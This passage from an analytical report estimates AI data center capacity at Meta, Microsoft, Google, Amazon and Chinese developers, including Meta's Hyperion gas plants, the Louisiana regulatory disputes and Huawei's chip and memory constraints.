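Only a small part of the 15 gigawatts can be traced to chips already running. New Carlisle and Colossus 1 together provide about 1.3 gigawatts. If Google delivered its full gigawatt on schedule and the SpaceX agreements now cover 1.1 gigawatts, the total would be about 3.1 gigawatts. The newsletter Measured AI projected 5 gigawatts for 2026, according to Parekh. To reach that, Anthropic would need nearly 2 gigawatts more from Amazon's other sites, Microsoft, Fluidstack and smaller suppliers by the end of December.

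Even with 5 gigawatts in total, Anthropic would not have all of it available for one training run. Its chips come from four makers, and developers normally train a model on one kind of chip, because different chips run at different speeds and need different software. New Carlisle, which has about a gigawatt of Amazon's chips on one campus, is the largest known site where Anthropic could train a model this way.

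## Campuses and fleets of Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, and also train their own models. Meta builds mainly for itself. All four have more data center capacity than they could use in a single training run.

### One campus or a whole fleet

A fleet's total capacity is a poor guide to the largest model its owner could train. Suppose a company has 6 gigawatts of IT power spread over 60 sites of 100 megawatts each. If it cleared three neighboring sites of other work and linked them, it would have 300 megawatts for one training run. A company with a single 500-megawatt campus could train a larger model.

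Most of a fleet is also used for other work, such as cloud customers' databases, video, search and advertising. Many older buildings do not suit AI chips, which need far more power and cooling per rack. Meta stopped construction of a data center in Temple, Texas, in late 2022 to redesign it for AI. According to Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Buildout Faces the Execution Test* (2026), the site opened in 2026 after more than four years of development, and Meta describes it as the company's first AI-optimized data center to enter operation.

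### Hyperion and its ten gas plants

Meta's largest planned campus is Hyperion, in rural Richland Parish, Louisiana. When Meta announced the project in December 2024, it planned to spend $10 billion on a 2,250-acre site. *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026) reports that Meta has since acquired another 1,400 acres. Meta now says the campus could grow to 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI projects that it will have 1,632 megawatts of IT power in 2028.

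At a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, those 1,632 megawatts would need 1,960 to 2,280 megawatts of facility power. Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest utility, is already building three gas plants with a total output of 2,262 megawatts for Hyperion, about enough for that part of the campus. It wants to build seven more for the expansion.

| | First three plants | Seven more plants |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2,262 MW | 5,278 MW |
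| Estimated cost | $3.2 billion at first | $12.9 billion |
| Location | Two in Richland Parish, one in St. Charles Parish | Four in Richland Parish, three in Pointe Coupee Parish |
| Power contract | 15 years, with up to three 5-year extensions | 20 years |
| Status in early December 2026 | Approved, under construction | Vote due on December 16 |

The first estimate works out to $1.4 billion per gigawatt and the second to $2.4 billion, about 70% more. The first group has also become more expensive. *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks* (Arbaje, 2026) reports that the projected cost of the first project, including related infrastructure, rose from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion in May. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reported in November that one of the plants was over its original budget.

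The ten plants would increase Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30%. It is unclear how much of their output Hyperion would use. If the 5 gigawatts is IT power, the campus would need 6 gigawatts at a PUE of 1.2, leaving about 1.5 gigawatts for reserves and other customers. In *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026), IEEFA, a research institute critical of the project, expects Hyperion to draw about four times the peak demand of New Orleans. That is roughly 5 gigawatts for the whole site, which would leave 2.5 gigawatts.

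### Regulatory approval

Louisiana's elected Public Service Commission approved the first three plants by four votes to one on August 20, 2025, according to Muller (2025), in *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project*. Environmental, consumer and industrial groups objected. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) reports that Entergy decided to build the plants itself because of the need for speed.

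Entergy applied to build the other seven in April 2026 under a new fast-track process called the Lightning Amendment. The process removes the usual requirement that a utility show its proposal is the cheapest way to meet demand, often by inviting offers from other power producers. Three groups have asked a state court to block the process while they challenge how the commission adopted it. They say the commission never told the public about it (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). An injunction could delay the December 16 vote.

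A separate lawsuit concerns how much electricity Meta needs. Entergy's application relies on Meta's own forecast of that need. Two advocacy groups, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Alliance for Affordable Energy, obtained a subpoena for the evidence behind the forecast and Meta's job estimates. An administrative law judge upheld the subpoena, but the commission overruled the judge in August by three votes to one (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). The groups appealed in late September (Arbaje, 2026, *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta*).

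The commissioners may therefore vote on $12.9 billion of power plants without seeing the evidence for the demand the plants are meant to serve. Regulators could have examined the documents confidentially, which would have protected Meta's legitimate interest in hiding its plans from competitors.

### A four-year lease and a 15-year power contract

Meta owns 20% of Hyperion through a joint venture it formed in October 2025, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the other 80%. Meta (2025) put the total development cost at about $27 billion, covering buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. If that pays for the 1,632 megawatts in Epoch AI's projection, the cost is $16.5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. This is between the $12 billion that Epoch AI gives as a typical construction cost and SB Energy's nearly $20 billion.

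The joint venture leases the campus to Meta for an initial four years, with options to extend. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may have to compensate the joint venture for a fall in the campus's value, up to a cap. This residual value guarantee reduces the risk to Blue Owl and the bondholders without committing Meta to 20 years of rent.

Meta has used the same model for a campus of about 1 gigawatt in El Paso, Texas, with BlackRock as the 80% owner. Meta says it can extend the four-year leases to 20 years, and that the guarantees have a threshold of about $13 billion, slightly more than the $12.5 billion of debt. Data Center Frontier reports that the El Paso bonds were offered at yields above 7%, about 0.4 percentage points higher than Hyperion's.

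A different contract covers Hyperion's electricity. Entergy's customer for the first data center is Laidley, a company that signed for 15 years. Laidley must pay minimum monthly charges meant to cover the yearly cost of the new plants, even if the data center uses less electricity than planned, and owes termination payments if it ends the contract early. A second company, Evest, is the customer for the expansion.

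### Who pays if Meta leaves

In January 2026, the two advocacy groups asked the commission to investigate the Blue Owl deal. They argued in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (Miller, 2026) that the deal weakened the protections the commission had relied on. Meta owned Laidley when the commission approved the plants, and a guarantee from Laidley's parent company backed part of the termination payments. According to the filing, Laidley now belongs to the joint venture's holding company, Beignet, which has no assets besides the data center and has not signed a guarantee.

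The groups also argue that Meta could leave as early as 2033. That would end Meta's lease but not Laidley's power contract, so Laidley would still owe Entergy the minimum charges but might have no tenant or other income to pay them. The residual value guarantee would not help Entergy directly, because it protects the campus's investors.

A guarantor normally remains bound after selling the company it guaranteed, but the wording of the original guarantee might release it. The advocates asked for a legal opinion on whether the parent is bound and whether Entergy would be paid before the investors. The request was reasonable, because the answer determines whether Entergy could collect from one of the world's richest companies or only from the owner of an empty data center.

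Even if Meta stays for the full term, the plants will outlast the contracts. *Entergy Wants to Fast-Track Gas Plants for Meta Data Center* (Arbaje, 2025) contrasts the first contract's 15-year term with plant lives of 30 to 40 years. The second contract is longer, but Entergy plans to spread the cost of the three Pointe Coupee plants over as many as 32 years. After 20 years of equal payments, 12/32 of their $5.8 billion cost, or $2.2 billion, would remain. About 10% of the cost of the four Richland plants, or $0.7 billion, would also be unpaid.

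That gives a total of $2.9 billion. Arbaje's estimate, which includes batteries and uses Entergy's own figure of 75% paid off, is $3.4 billion. That is an average of about $3,100 for each of Entergy Louisiana's 1.1 million customers, though large industrial users would pay much more than households. In return, customers would have 5.3 gigawatts of 20-year-old gas plants for a quarter of the original price. Whether that was a bargain or a waste of money would depend largely on whether the state needed the electricity.

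An early exit would be worse for other customers because Entergy could ask to keep the plants and charge them the remaining cost. According to expert testimony for the advocates, those customers would then bear all the financial risk. Entergy would have an incentive to keep the plants because it earns a return of about 9.7% on such investments.

### Would other customers benefit?

Entergy says Meta will pay its full cost of service and that the second agreement will save other customers about $2 billion over 20 years. According to Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana breaks ground on new state-of-the-art generation facilities*, the first agreement should save them $650 million over 15 years, partly by lowering storm charges by about 10%. A very large customer can take on a share of a utility's fixed costs, such as repairing lines after hurricanes. Meta has also promised $140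 million for energy efficiency and funding for up to 2.5 gigawatts of solar power.

The $2 billion benefit is the difference between the $30.4 billion of revenue Entergy expects from the second project over 20 years and the $28.5 billion of costs it expects. If Meta does not renew its contract, the benefit falls to $991 million, and costs only 3.5% higher than expected would eliminate it. The first project's construction estimate has already risen by more than 10%. Comparing that increase with the 3.5% margin somewhat overstates the risk, because construction is only part of the $28.5 billion and Meta's minimum charges include construction costs.

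Fuel is a more serious weakness in Entergy's case. The minimum charges exclude fuel, gas transportation and major maintenance, and all of Entergy's customers share those costs. If Meta used less electricity than expected, it would pay a smaller share of the fixed pipeline and maintenance costs. Entergy assumed that the data center would run close to its peak load nearly all the time and did not test lower usage. The advocates also suggest having Meta reduce its demand for a few hours a year, which could make some of the plants unnecessary. Entergy rejected the idea because Meta was not interested.

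Costs can still reach other customers, as a dispute over another plant shows. Entergy wants to buy Cottonwood, an existing 1,263-megawatt gas plant in Texas. It says the purchase is not for any single customer and cites a 2023 plan that already showed a power shortage from 2027. R. Lane Sisung, a consultant for the commission's staff, agreed that Entergy would eventually need more power but found that Meta's demand was the main cause of the near-term shortage.

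On December 4, Meta agreed to cover $331 million of costs to settle the dispute (Mckendry, 2026, *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal*). Of that, Laidley would pay $238 million toward another Entergy plant, and Evest would pay $93 million for equipment. A typical household's bill would rise by $3.60 a month in the first year, compared with $7.27 under the original proposal. Sisung expects the increase to fall to 84 cents by late 2030. The settlement also needs the commission's approval.

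### Prometheus in Ohio

Meta's largest running AI site is Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) estimates that it had 471 megawatts of IT power in October and projects 1,022 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. Meta has built it from weatherproof tents, rented data centers and conventional buildings, which let it install chips before permanent buildings were ready. At 40% utilization, the chips already there could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ 16-bit operations in 90 days, more than three times as many as the largest publicly estimated training run used.

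Part of the power comes from gas plants beside the data centers. The pipeline company Williams agreed to build two 200-megawatt plants, Socrates North and South, and run them for ten years. *White House wins pledge from tech firms* (Buntz, 2026) reports a price of $1.6 billion, including pipelines. This works out to $4 billion per gigawatt, twice what Anthropic reportedly paid per gigawatt for its generators.

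Williams's Socrates South gas plant started operating in August 2026 with no connection to the public grid. *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity* (Fisher and Abi-Nader, 2026) reports that this took 17 months from the first regulatory filing, compared with six to ten years for a typical new supply, and credits a 2025 Ohio law that clarified the rules for off-grid plants. Unlike xAI in Southaven, Williams got the state's approval first, so on-site gas can be fast without a dispute over missing permits.

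| Gas plant at Prometheus | Capacity | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates South | 200 MW | Operating since August 2026 |
| Socrates North | 200 MW | Approved |
| Socrates the Younger | 250 MW, with batteries | Approved in June 2026 |
| NEO | 500 MW | Public hearing in October 2026 |

On-site gas capacity totals 1,150 megawatts, while the finished campus would need about 1,230 megawatts at a PUE of 1.2. On-site gas alone could not run the campus, especially with machines out for maintenance. Cleanview notes that other buildings there use the grid, and it expects Meta to connect the gas-powered buildings too when the Williams contract ends.

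Becker (2026) says in *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board*, an appeal to oppose the NEO plant, that the plant could emit nearly 3.5 million tons of greenhouse gases and 243 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Socrates South uses 15 simple-cycle turbines and 15 engines. Becker also calls Prometheus the world's first one-gigawatt data center, but it was less than half that size in October.

Meta does not publish its total capacity. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that the company would have more than 1.3 million AI chips by the end of that year. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would need about 1.8 gigawatts of IT power. Meta needs many of these chips for advertising and recommendations, but it has no large cloud business that needs the rest. It could plausibly use all of Prometheus for a training run, or about a quarter of its AI capacity.

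It may also rent out some of its capacity. Data Center Frontier describes early talks in July to supply Anthropic with as much as $10 billion of computing over about two years. That amount would buy around 150 megawatts at the price Anthropic was paying SpaceX in June, or 400 to 500 megawatts at Cleanview's estimate of revenue per megawatt.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft has two large AI campuses called Fairwater. The one near Atlanta has about 636 megawatts of IT power, and the one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has about 369. Epoch AI projects that the Wisconsin campus will reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which would make it the largest AI data center it tracks. Microsoft would have to add about 1,900 megawatts there in about a year and a half, which is almost twice the present capacity of New Carlisle.

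Microsoft links the Fairwater sites with a dedicated fiber network so that a training job can use more than one of them. In Atlanta, it saves money and construction time by relying on a dependable grid connection instead of installing backup generators for the AI chips.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast published around the beginning of November 2025 that the company's biggest problem was power and the speed of construction, not a shortage of chips. He said Microsoft could end up with chips in storage because it had no finished buildings with electricity to put them in. His use of "power" included completed buildings, so the remark does not mean that the United States had run out of electricity.

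Since then Microsoft has expanded quickly but has not caught up with demand. In January 2026 Nadella told investors that Microsoft had added nearly a gigawatt in one quarter. Buntz cites an estimate by the research firm Futurum that a lack of power was holding up $80 billion of cloud orders. In October 2026 some of the capacity Microsoft rents was still behind schedule.

Microsoft does not publish its total capacity. Buntz gives about 2 gigawatts, but Microsoft said it added that much in the year to June 2025 alone. Microsoft used about 24 terawatt-hours of electricity in its 2023 fiscal year, an average of 2.7 gigawatts. If its data centers ran at 60 to 80% of capacity, it had roughly 3.4 to 4.6 gigawatts then. Adding those 2 gigawatts and another gigawatt added later gives 6.4 to 7.6 gigawatts by the end of 2025. The true figure is probably higher, because this sum leaves out more than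 a year of construction.

Microsoft could use only a small part of this capacity for its own models. OpenAI promised in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Anthropic has a minimum commitment of $44.9 billion. Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview, released in August 2025, on about 15,000 H100s, which would need roughly 21 megawatts. A quarter of the Atlanta campus would be enough to repeat the largest known training run. A one-gigawatt run would take nearly all the capacity now at both Fairwater sites, including whatever OpenAI uses.

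### Google's fleet and Intersect

Google probably has the most computing available for its own frontier models. SemiAnalysis compared SpaceX's 13-gigawatt target with everything Google has built since 1999, which suggests that Google's fleet is about 13 gigawatts. But Google's data centers consumed about 31 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 3.5 gigawatts, which implies a capacity of only 4.4 to 5.9 gigawatts at 60 to 80% use. The fleet would have had to more than double in two years to reach 13 gigawatts. That is possible, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, over twice its 2025 total. The 13 gigawatts may also include sites that are not yet running.

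Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a training run that used groups of 8,960 TPUs in multiple locations, but does not name the locations. Google has clusters of campuses around Omaha and Council Bluffs, on the border of Nebraska and Iowa, and in central Ohio. Such clusters suit training because data travels only a short distance between sites. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, an article in the newsletter Measured AI, describes Meta and Google as rivals across the road in central Ohio.

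No Google campus is among the three largest running sites in Epoch AI's ranking, so the largest Google campus it tracks has less than 824 megawatts of IT power. The ranking mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later and could miss older campuses with new AI buildings. A ranking of single sites also understates how much power Google could use for one model.

To get electricity faster, Alphabet agreed in December 2025 to buy Intersect, a developer of power plants and data center sites, for $4.75 billion in cash plus debt. Intersect expected to have 10.8 gigawatts of projects "online or in development" by 2028, a figure that includes both operating and planned projects. In June 2026 the two companies launched the Meitner Energy Center in the Texas Panhandle, where more than a gigawatt of wind, solar, storage and gas capacity will supply a new data center, according to *Google Launches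 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center* (Patel, 2026). Unless the data center also uses the grid, it must need less power than that total, because wind and solar plants rarely produce their full output and batteries only store electricity.

Google also rents capacity. Reuters reported in June 2025 that the cloud company CoreWeave would supply Google with computing capacity to resell to OpenAI. At Lake Mariner in New York, Google has instead guaranteed lease payments for a campus that Anthropic uses. Neither arrangement gives Google more capacity for Gemini.

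Google competes for capacity in its own data centers mainly with its cloud customers. Cloud revenue grew 82% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and Google has promised Anthropic about 6 gigawatts over several years. But even a tenth of a 13-gigawatt fleet would provide about 1.1 gigawatts of IT power, enough for a one-gigawatt training run if Google could link the sites.

### Amazon's additions and GW Ranch

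Amazon has been adding capacity faster than the other three. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company had added over 3.8 gigawatts in 12 months. He said its cloud business had twice as much power capacity as in 2022 and would double it again by 2027.

Amazon added at least 3.8 gigawatts after 2022. If that doubled its capacity, the fleet had at least 7.6 gigawatts in October 2025. The total was probably well above that, since Amazon also built data centers in 2023 and 2024. Another doubling would bring it to at least 15 gigawatts.

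GW Ranch, a gas project in West Texas, could support some of the later growth. Its developer, Pacifico Energy, plans a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Pecos County with no grid connection. In early 2026 Texas regulators approved 7.65 gigawatts of gas generation for it, about 1.5 times the planned load, compared with 1.3 times at OpenAI's Frontier campus.

The permit covers power plants, so it does not add to Amazon's computing capacity. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, filling the whole campus would cost about $150 billion, three-quarters of the $200 billion that Amazon expected to invest in 2026. The full 5 gigawatts is therefore best treated as announced capacity.

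Anthropic uses Amazon's largest site, New Carlisle. Amazon has promised up to 5 gigawatts to Anthropic and 2 gigawatts to OpenAI, which together almost equal the minimum size of its whole fleet in 2025. Amazon also trains its own Nova models and could repeat the largest known training run with about 2% of its capacity. A much larger run would compete for capacity with customers who have already signed contracts.

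| Company | Estimated total capacity | Largest running site, IT power | Plausible share for its own frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 1.8 GW of IT power for AI, end of 2025 | Prometheus, 471 MW | About a quarter, or 0.5 GW |
| Microsoft | At least 6.4 GW, end of 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, 636 MW | 2 to 10%, or 0.1 to 0.6 GW |
| Google | Up to about 13 GW, late 2026 | Under 824 MW | About 10%, or 1.1 GW |
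| Amazon | At least 7.6 GW, October 2025 | New Carlisle, 1,037 MW, used by Anthropic | 2 to 5%, or 0.2 to 0.4 GW |

The shares are rough judgments based on each company's other commitments. None of the four publishes how it divides its computing.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy new generation for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades they need. They also agreed to negotiate separate electricity rates and to pay for the infrastructure whether or not they use the power. Other terms cover backup generation during grid emergencies and training for local workers.

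The pledge is voluntary. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) declares the pledge's commitments national policy and records that seven companies accepted them, but sets no penalty for breaking them. Guillén's *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (2026) reports that President Trump announced almost 200 more signers in July, including Republican governors, legislators and utilities. Critics called it a photo opportunity.

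A voluntary promise can still influence negotiations, because publicly breaking one gives regulators and opponents an easy argument against the company. But the enforceable terms come from contracts and state rules. In Wisconsin, a tariff could require Oracle to post more than $7 billion in collateral for a one-gigawatt campus. In Georgia, OpenAI has signed a 25-year contract for 3.2 gigawatts, with deliveries from 2028 to 2032, and says it will cover the infrastructure costs. At a PUE of 1.4, that contract adds about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power to the 17.3 gigawatts counted for OpenAI earlier.

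Under a framework Governor Jeff Landry introduced in October, companies that want Louisiana's sales tax exemption for data centers must describe in writing how they will protect existing customers. Logan Atkinson Burke, who directs the Alliance for Affordable Energy, told Mckendry that the state can use the tax break as leverage but has no clear legal way to force compliance.

The pledge also does not cover the effect of data center demand on electricity prices. Buntz reports that PJM's market monitor attributed $21.3 billion, or 45%, of the cost of three capacity auctions to forecasts of data center demand.

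## Chinese, Gulf and European organizations

At least two data centers in China have more than the 150 megawatts of IT power used for the largest publicly estimated training run. Neither could repeat that run within 90 days, because Huawei's chips do less computing per megawatt than Nvidia's. China has ample electricity but too few good chips. Developers in the Gulf depend on US export licenses, and Mistral, the leading European developer, still has only small sites.

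The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

### China's electricity advantage

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030. OpenAI has warned that this "electron gap" threatens the American lead in AI, and Musk has predicted that China will have far more computing power than the rest of the world.

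Both have an interest in that argument, since they want faster approval for power plants in the United States. But Chinese developers do seem to get power easily. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes the country's data center industry as largely free of power constraints and routinely finishing 100-megawatt facilities in under a year. Yet the largest AI data centers are not in China, so electricity is probably not the main limit on AI.

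### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI sites for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. Huawei, the country's biggest AI chip developer, owns the chips at this campus in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images show nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones. The buildings in the North zone have few or no cooling towers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye excluded them and estimated from the cooling equipment that four other buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

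Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. In some images the cooling fans had colored "ghosts", a sign that they were turning, and one image seemed to show water vapor above a cooling tower. The fourth was complete, and Epoch AI expects it to start operating around December 22.

The 286 megawatts is an upper limit. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 170 megawatts for the three operating buildings and 216 for all four. These lower figures allow for empty racks, since only about 76% of racks in the surrounding development zone are reportedly occupied.

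Satellite images don't show the chips, so Cottier and Bye estimated their number from Huawei's sales. Assuming that chips start running four months after sale, they concluded that Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 2, or 13% at the top of the range.

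The interval is wide, but the central estimate is plausible because it implies that Horinger had received 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold, a reasonable share for a flagship site. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

### Computing per megawatt

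The next table shows each site's computing capacity divided by its IT power. The American figures are Epoch AI's estimates from late November, when it put Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts.

| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | Huawei 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Huawei 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
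| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Abilene | Nvidia GB200 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

A megawatt at Colossus 2 provides about 2.5 times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger. Each Huawei chip at Horinger needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of other equipment, and is 0.76 times as fast as an H100. An Nvidia chip at Colossus 2 needs about 2.2 kilowatts but is 2.5 times as fast as an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives a similar power figure for Huawei: nearly 600 kilowatts for a system of 384 chips, or about 1.6 kilowatts per chip.

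The gap in computing between the two sites exists mainly because Huawei has filled far fewer megawatts with chips, and inefficient chips explain less than half of it. The study's 7% matches the August figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which gives 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 then had 5.6 times Horinger's IT power and 2.5 times its computing per megawatt, which multiply to a 14-fold difference in computing.

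China could supply enough electricity for Huawei to make up the difference. Huawei would need about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power to match the August capacity of Colossus 2 with the hardware at Horinger. Including cooling, that is about 1% of the generating capacity China plans to add in an average year. The share of actual output would be higher, because much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which on average produce well below their maximum, but even a few percent would be manageable. Huawei would also need almost 1.5 million 910C chips, and it had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

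The three thresholds for training runs assume American hardware, so a Chinese developer would need more power for the same computing.

| Threshold | IT power with the hardware at Horinger |
|---|---|
| Current run, 150 MW at Abilene | About 390 MW |
| 1 GW run at Abilene | About 2,600 MW |
| 2 GW run on the chips planned for New Mexico | About 12,000 MW |

Horinger has enough power to pass the first threshold, but in 90 days it could complete only about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit precision at 40% utilization. That is less than half of what 150 megawatts at Abilene could complete in the same time. Horinger would need about six months to match the largest publicly estimated training run. An efficient developer could still train a strong model there, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than half of Horinger's 90-day total.

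Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, will not improve the ratio. It has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. Horinger's next building, due in early 2028, will use it and should add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 270 per megawatt. According to Epoch AI, Huawei made the chip's processor dies much smaller than the 910C's, probably because its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, produces too many defective large ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies.

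### Why Huawei cannot make more chips

Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Their full analysis puts Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

The immediate shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. US export controls restrict China's access to foreign supplies, and domestic production is still small. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are a version that probably uses slower, more common memory. This version is designed for one stage of inference, so it is less useful for training. Another 430,000 chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

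Running all 1.5 million chips would take roughly 2.5 gigawatts of IT power, at 1.5 to 1.8 kilowatts each. Everlyn and colleagues count about 20 gigawatts of Chinese data center projects with delivery dates, so Huawei could fill only a small part of that capacity in a year. Huawei has postponed global sales of its AI chips because demand in China is so high (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

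More Chinese memory will help, but Epoch AI doubts that it will close Huawei's gap with Nvidia this decade. It expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these would give Nvidia about a 100-fold advantage in 2028, so Huawei's output would be around 1% of Nvidia's if Huawei used only Chinese memory.

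### The largest Chinese companies

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is probably the Chinese company with the most capacity. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States, and that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the Chinese total. That would be nearly 5 gigawatts, almost all of it rented, and much of it must serve ByteDance's apps. The figure is uncertain because published estimates of the national total differ by a factor of 15.

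ByteDance may also be the user of the Bayin Ulanqab campus, which the data center company VNET is building. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) projects growth from 221 to 700 megawatts of IT power by September 2027, but calls ByteDance's role speculative. The chips now installed could supply as much compute as the largest publicly estimated training run in about four months. The finished site would have 388,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what 150 megawatts of the chips at Abilene would provide and about a third of what a gigawatt of them would.

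Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, may have an even larger site. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* reports that the company has finished a one-gigawatt facility that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. The claim comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg, and the site's location is unknown. If the gigawatt is IT power, filling the site with 910Cs would take about 670,000 chips, nearly half of Huawei's expected output for 2026. The building is almost certainly much larger than Z.ai can fill soon.

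DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The chips would need about 280 megawatts but provide only about as much computing as Horinger has now. They would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Alibaba and DeepSeek both have sites in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap wind and solar power. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) counts 84 data center projects there by the end of 2025, with a total investment of more than $74 billion. In Zhengzhou, the computer maker Sugon has opened a cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerator cards. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, calls it the first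 fully homegrown cluster of that size.

Chinese companies also have less money to spend than American ones. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier. ByteDance raised its planned AI infrastructure spending for 2026 from 160 billion yuan to over 200 billion, or roughly $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* reported that the company was discussing as much as $70 billion. If ByteDance spends that much and the other three keep up their second-quarter pace, the four will invest about $150 billion a year. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for a single year.

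### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can avoid part of the chip shortage by using data centers in other countries. ServerNews cites an estimate that foreign cloud services will give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is 12 times the capacity of Horinger and more than Huawei's output for the year.

Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese companies to lease nearly 4 gigawatts of capacity abroad by 2029, twice as much as in 2026. ByteDance's foreign projects include one in Thailand worth $25 billion. At these sites, Chinese developers don't benefit from China's cheap electricity and have to compete with other companies for power and land.

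Foreign capacity is still attractive to Chinese companies because Nvidia's chips have much better software than Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. A Chinese company could carry out a larger training run abroad than at any known site in China, if the United States allows it to rent the chips.

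### G42 and Humain

Most of the largest planned capacity in the Gulf states is for American companies. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which includes the one-gigawatt site planned for OpenAI. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that also develops Arabic language models, is building the campus. Reuters reported that month that a preliminary agreement would give G42 a fifth of the Emirates' imported Nvidia chips and American companies the rest. If the electricity were divided the same way, G42 would have about one gigawatt of facility power at the finished campus, or 0.7 to 0.8 gigawatts of IT power.

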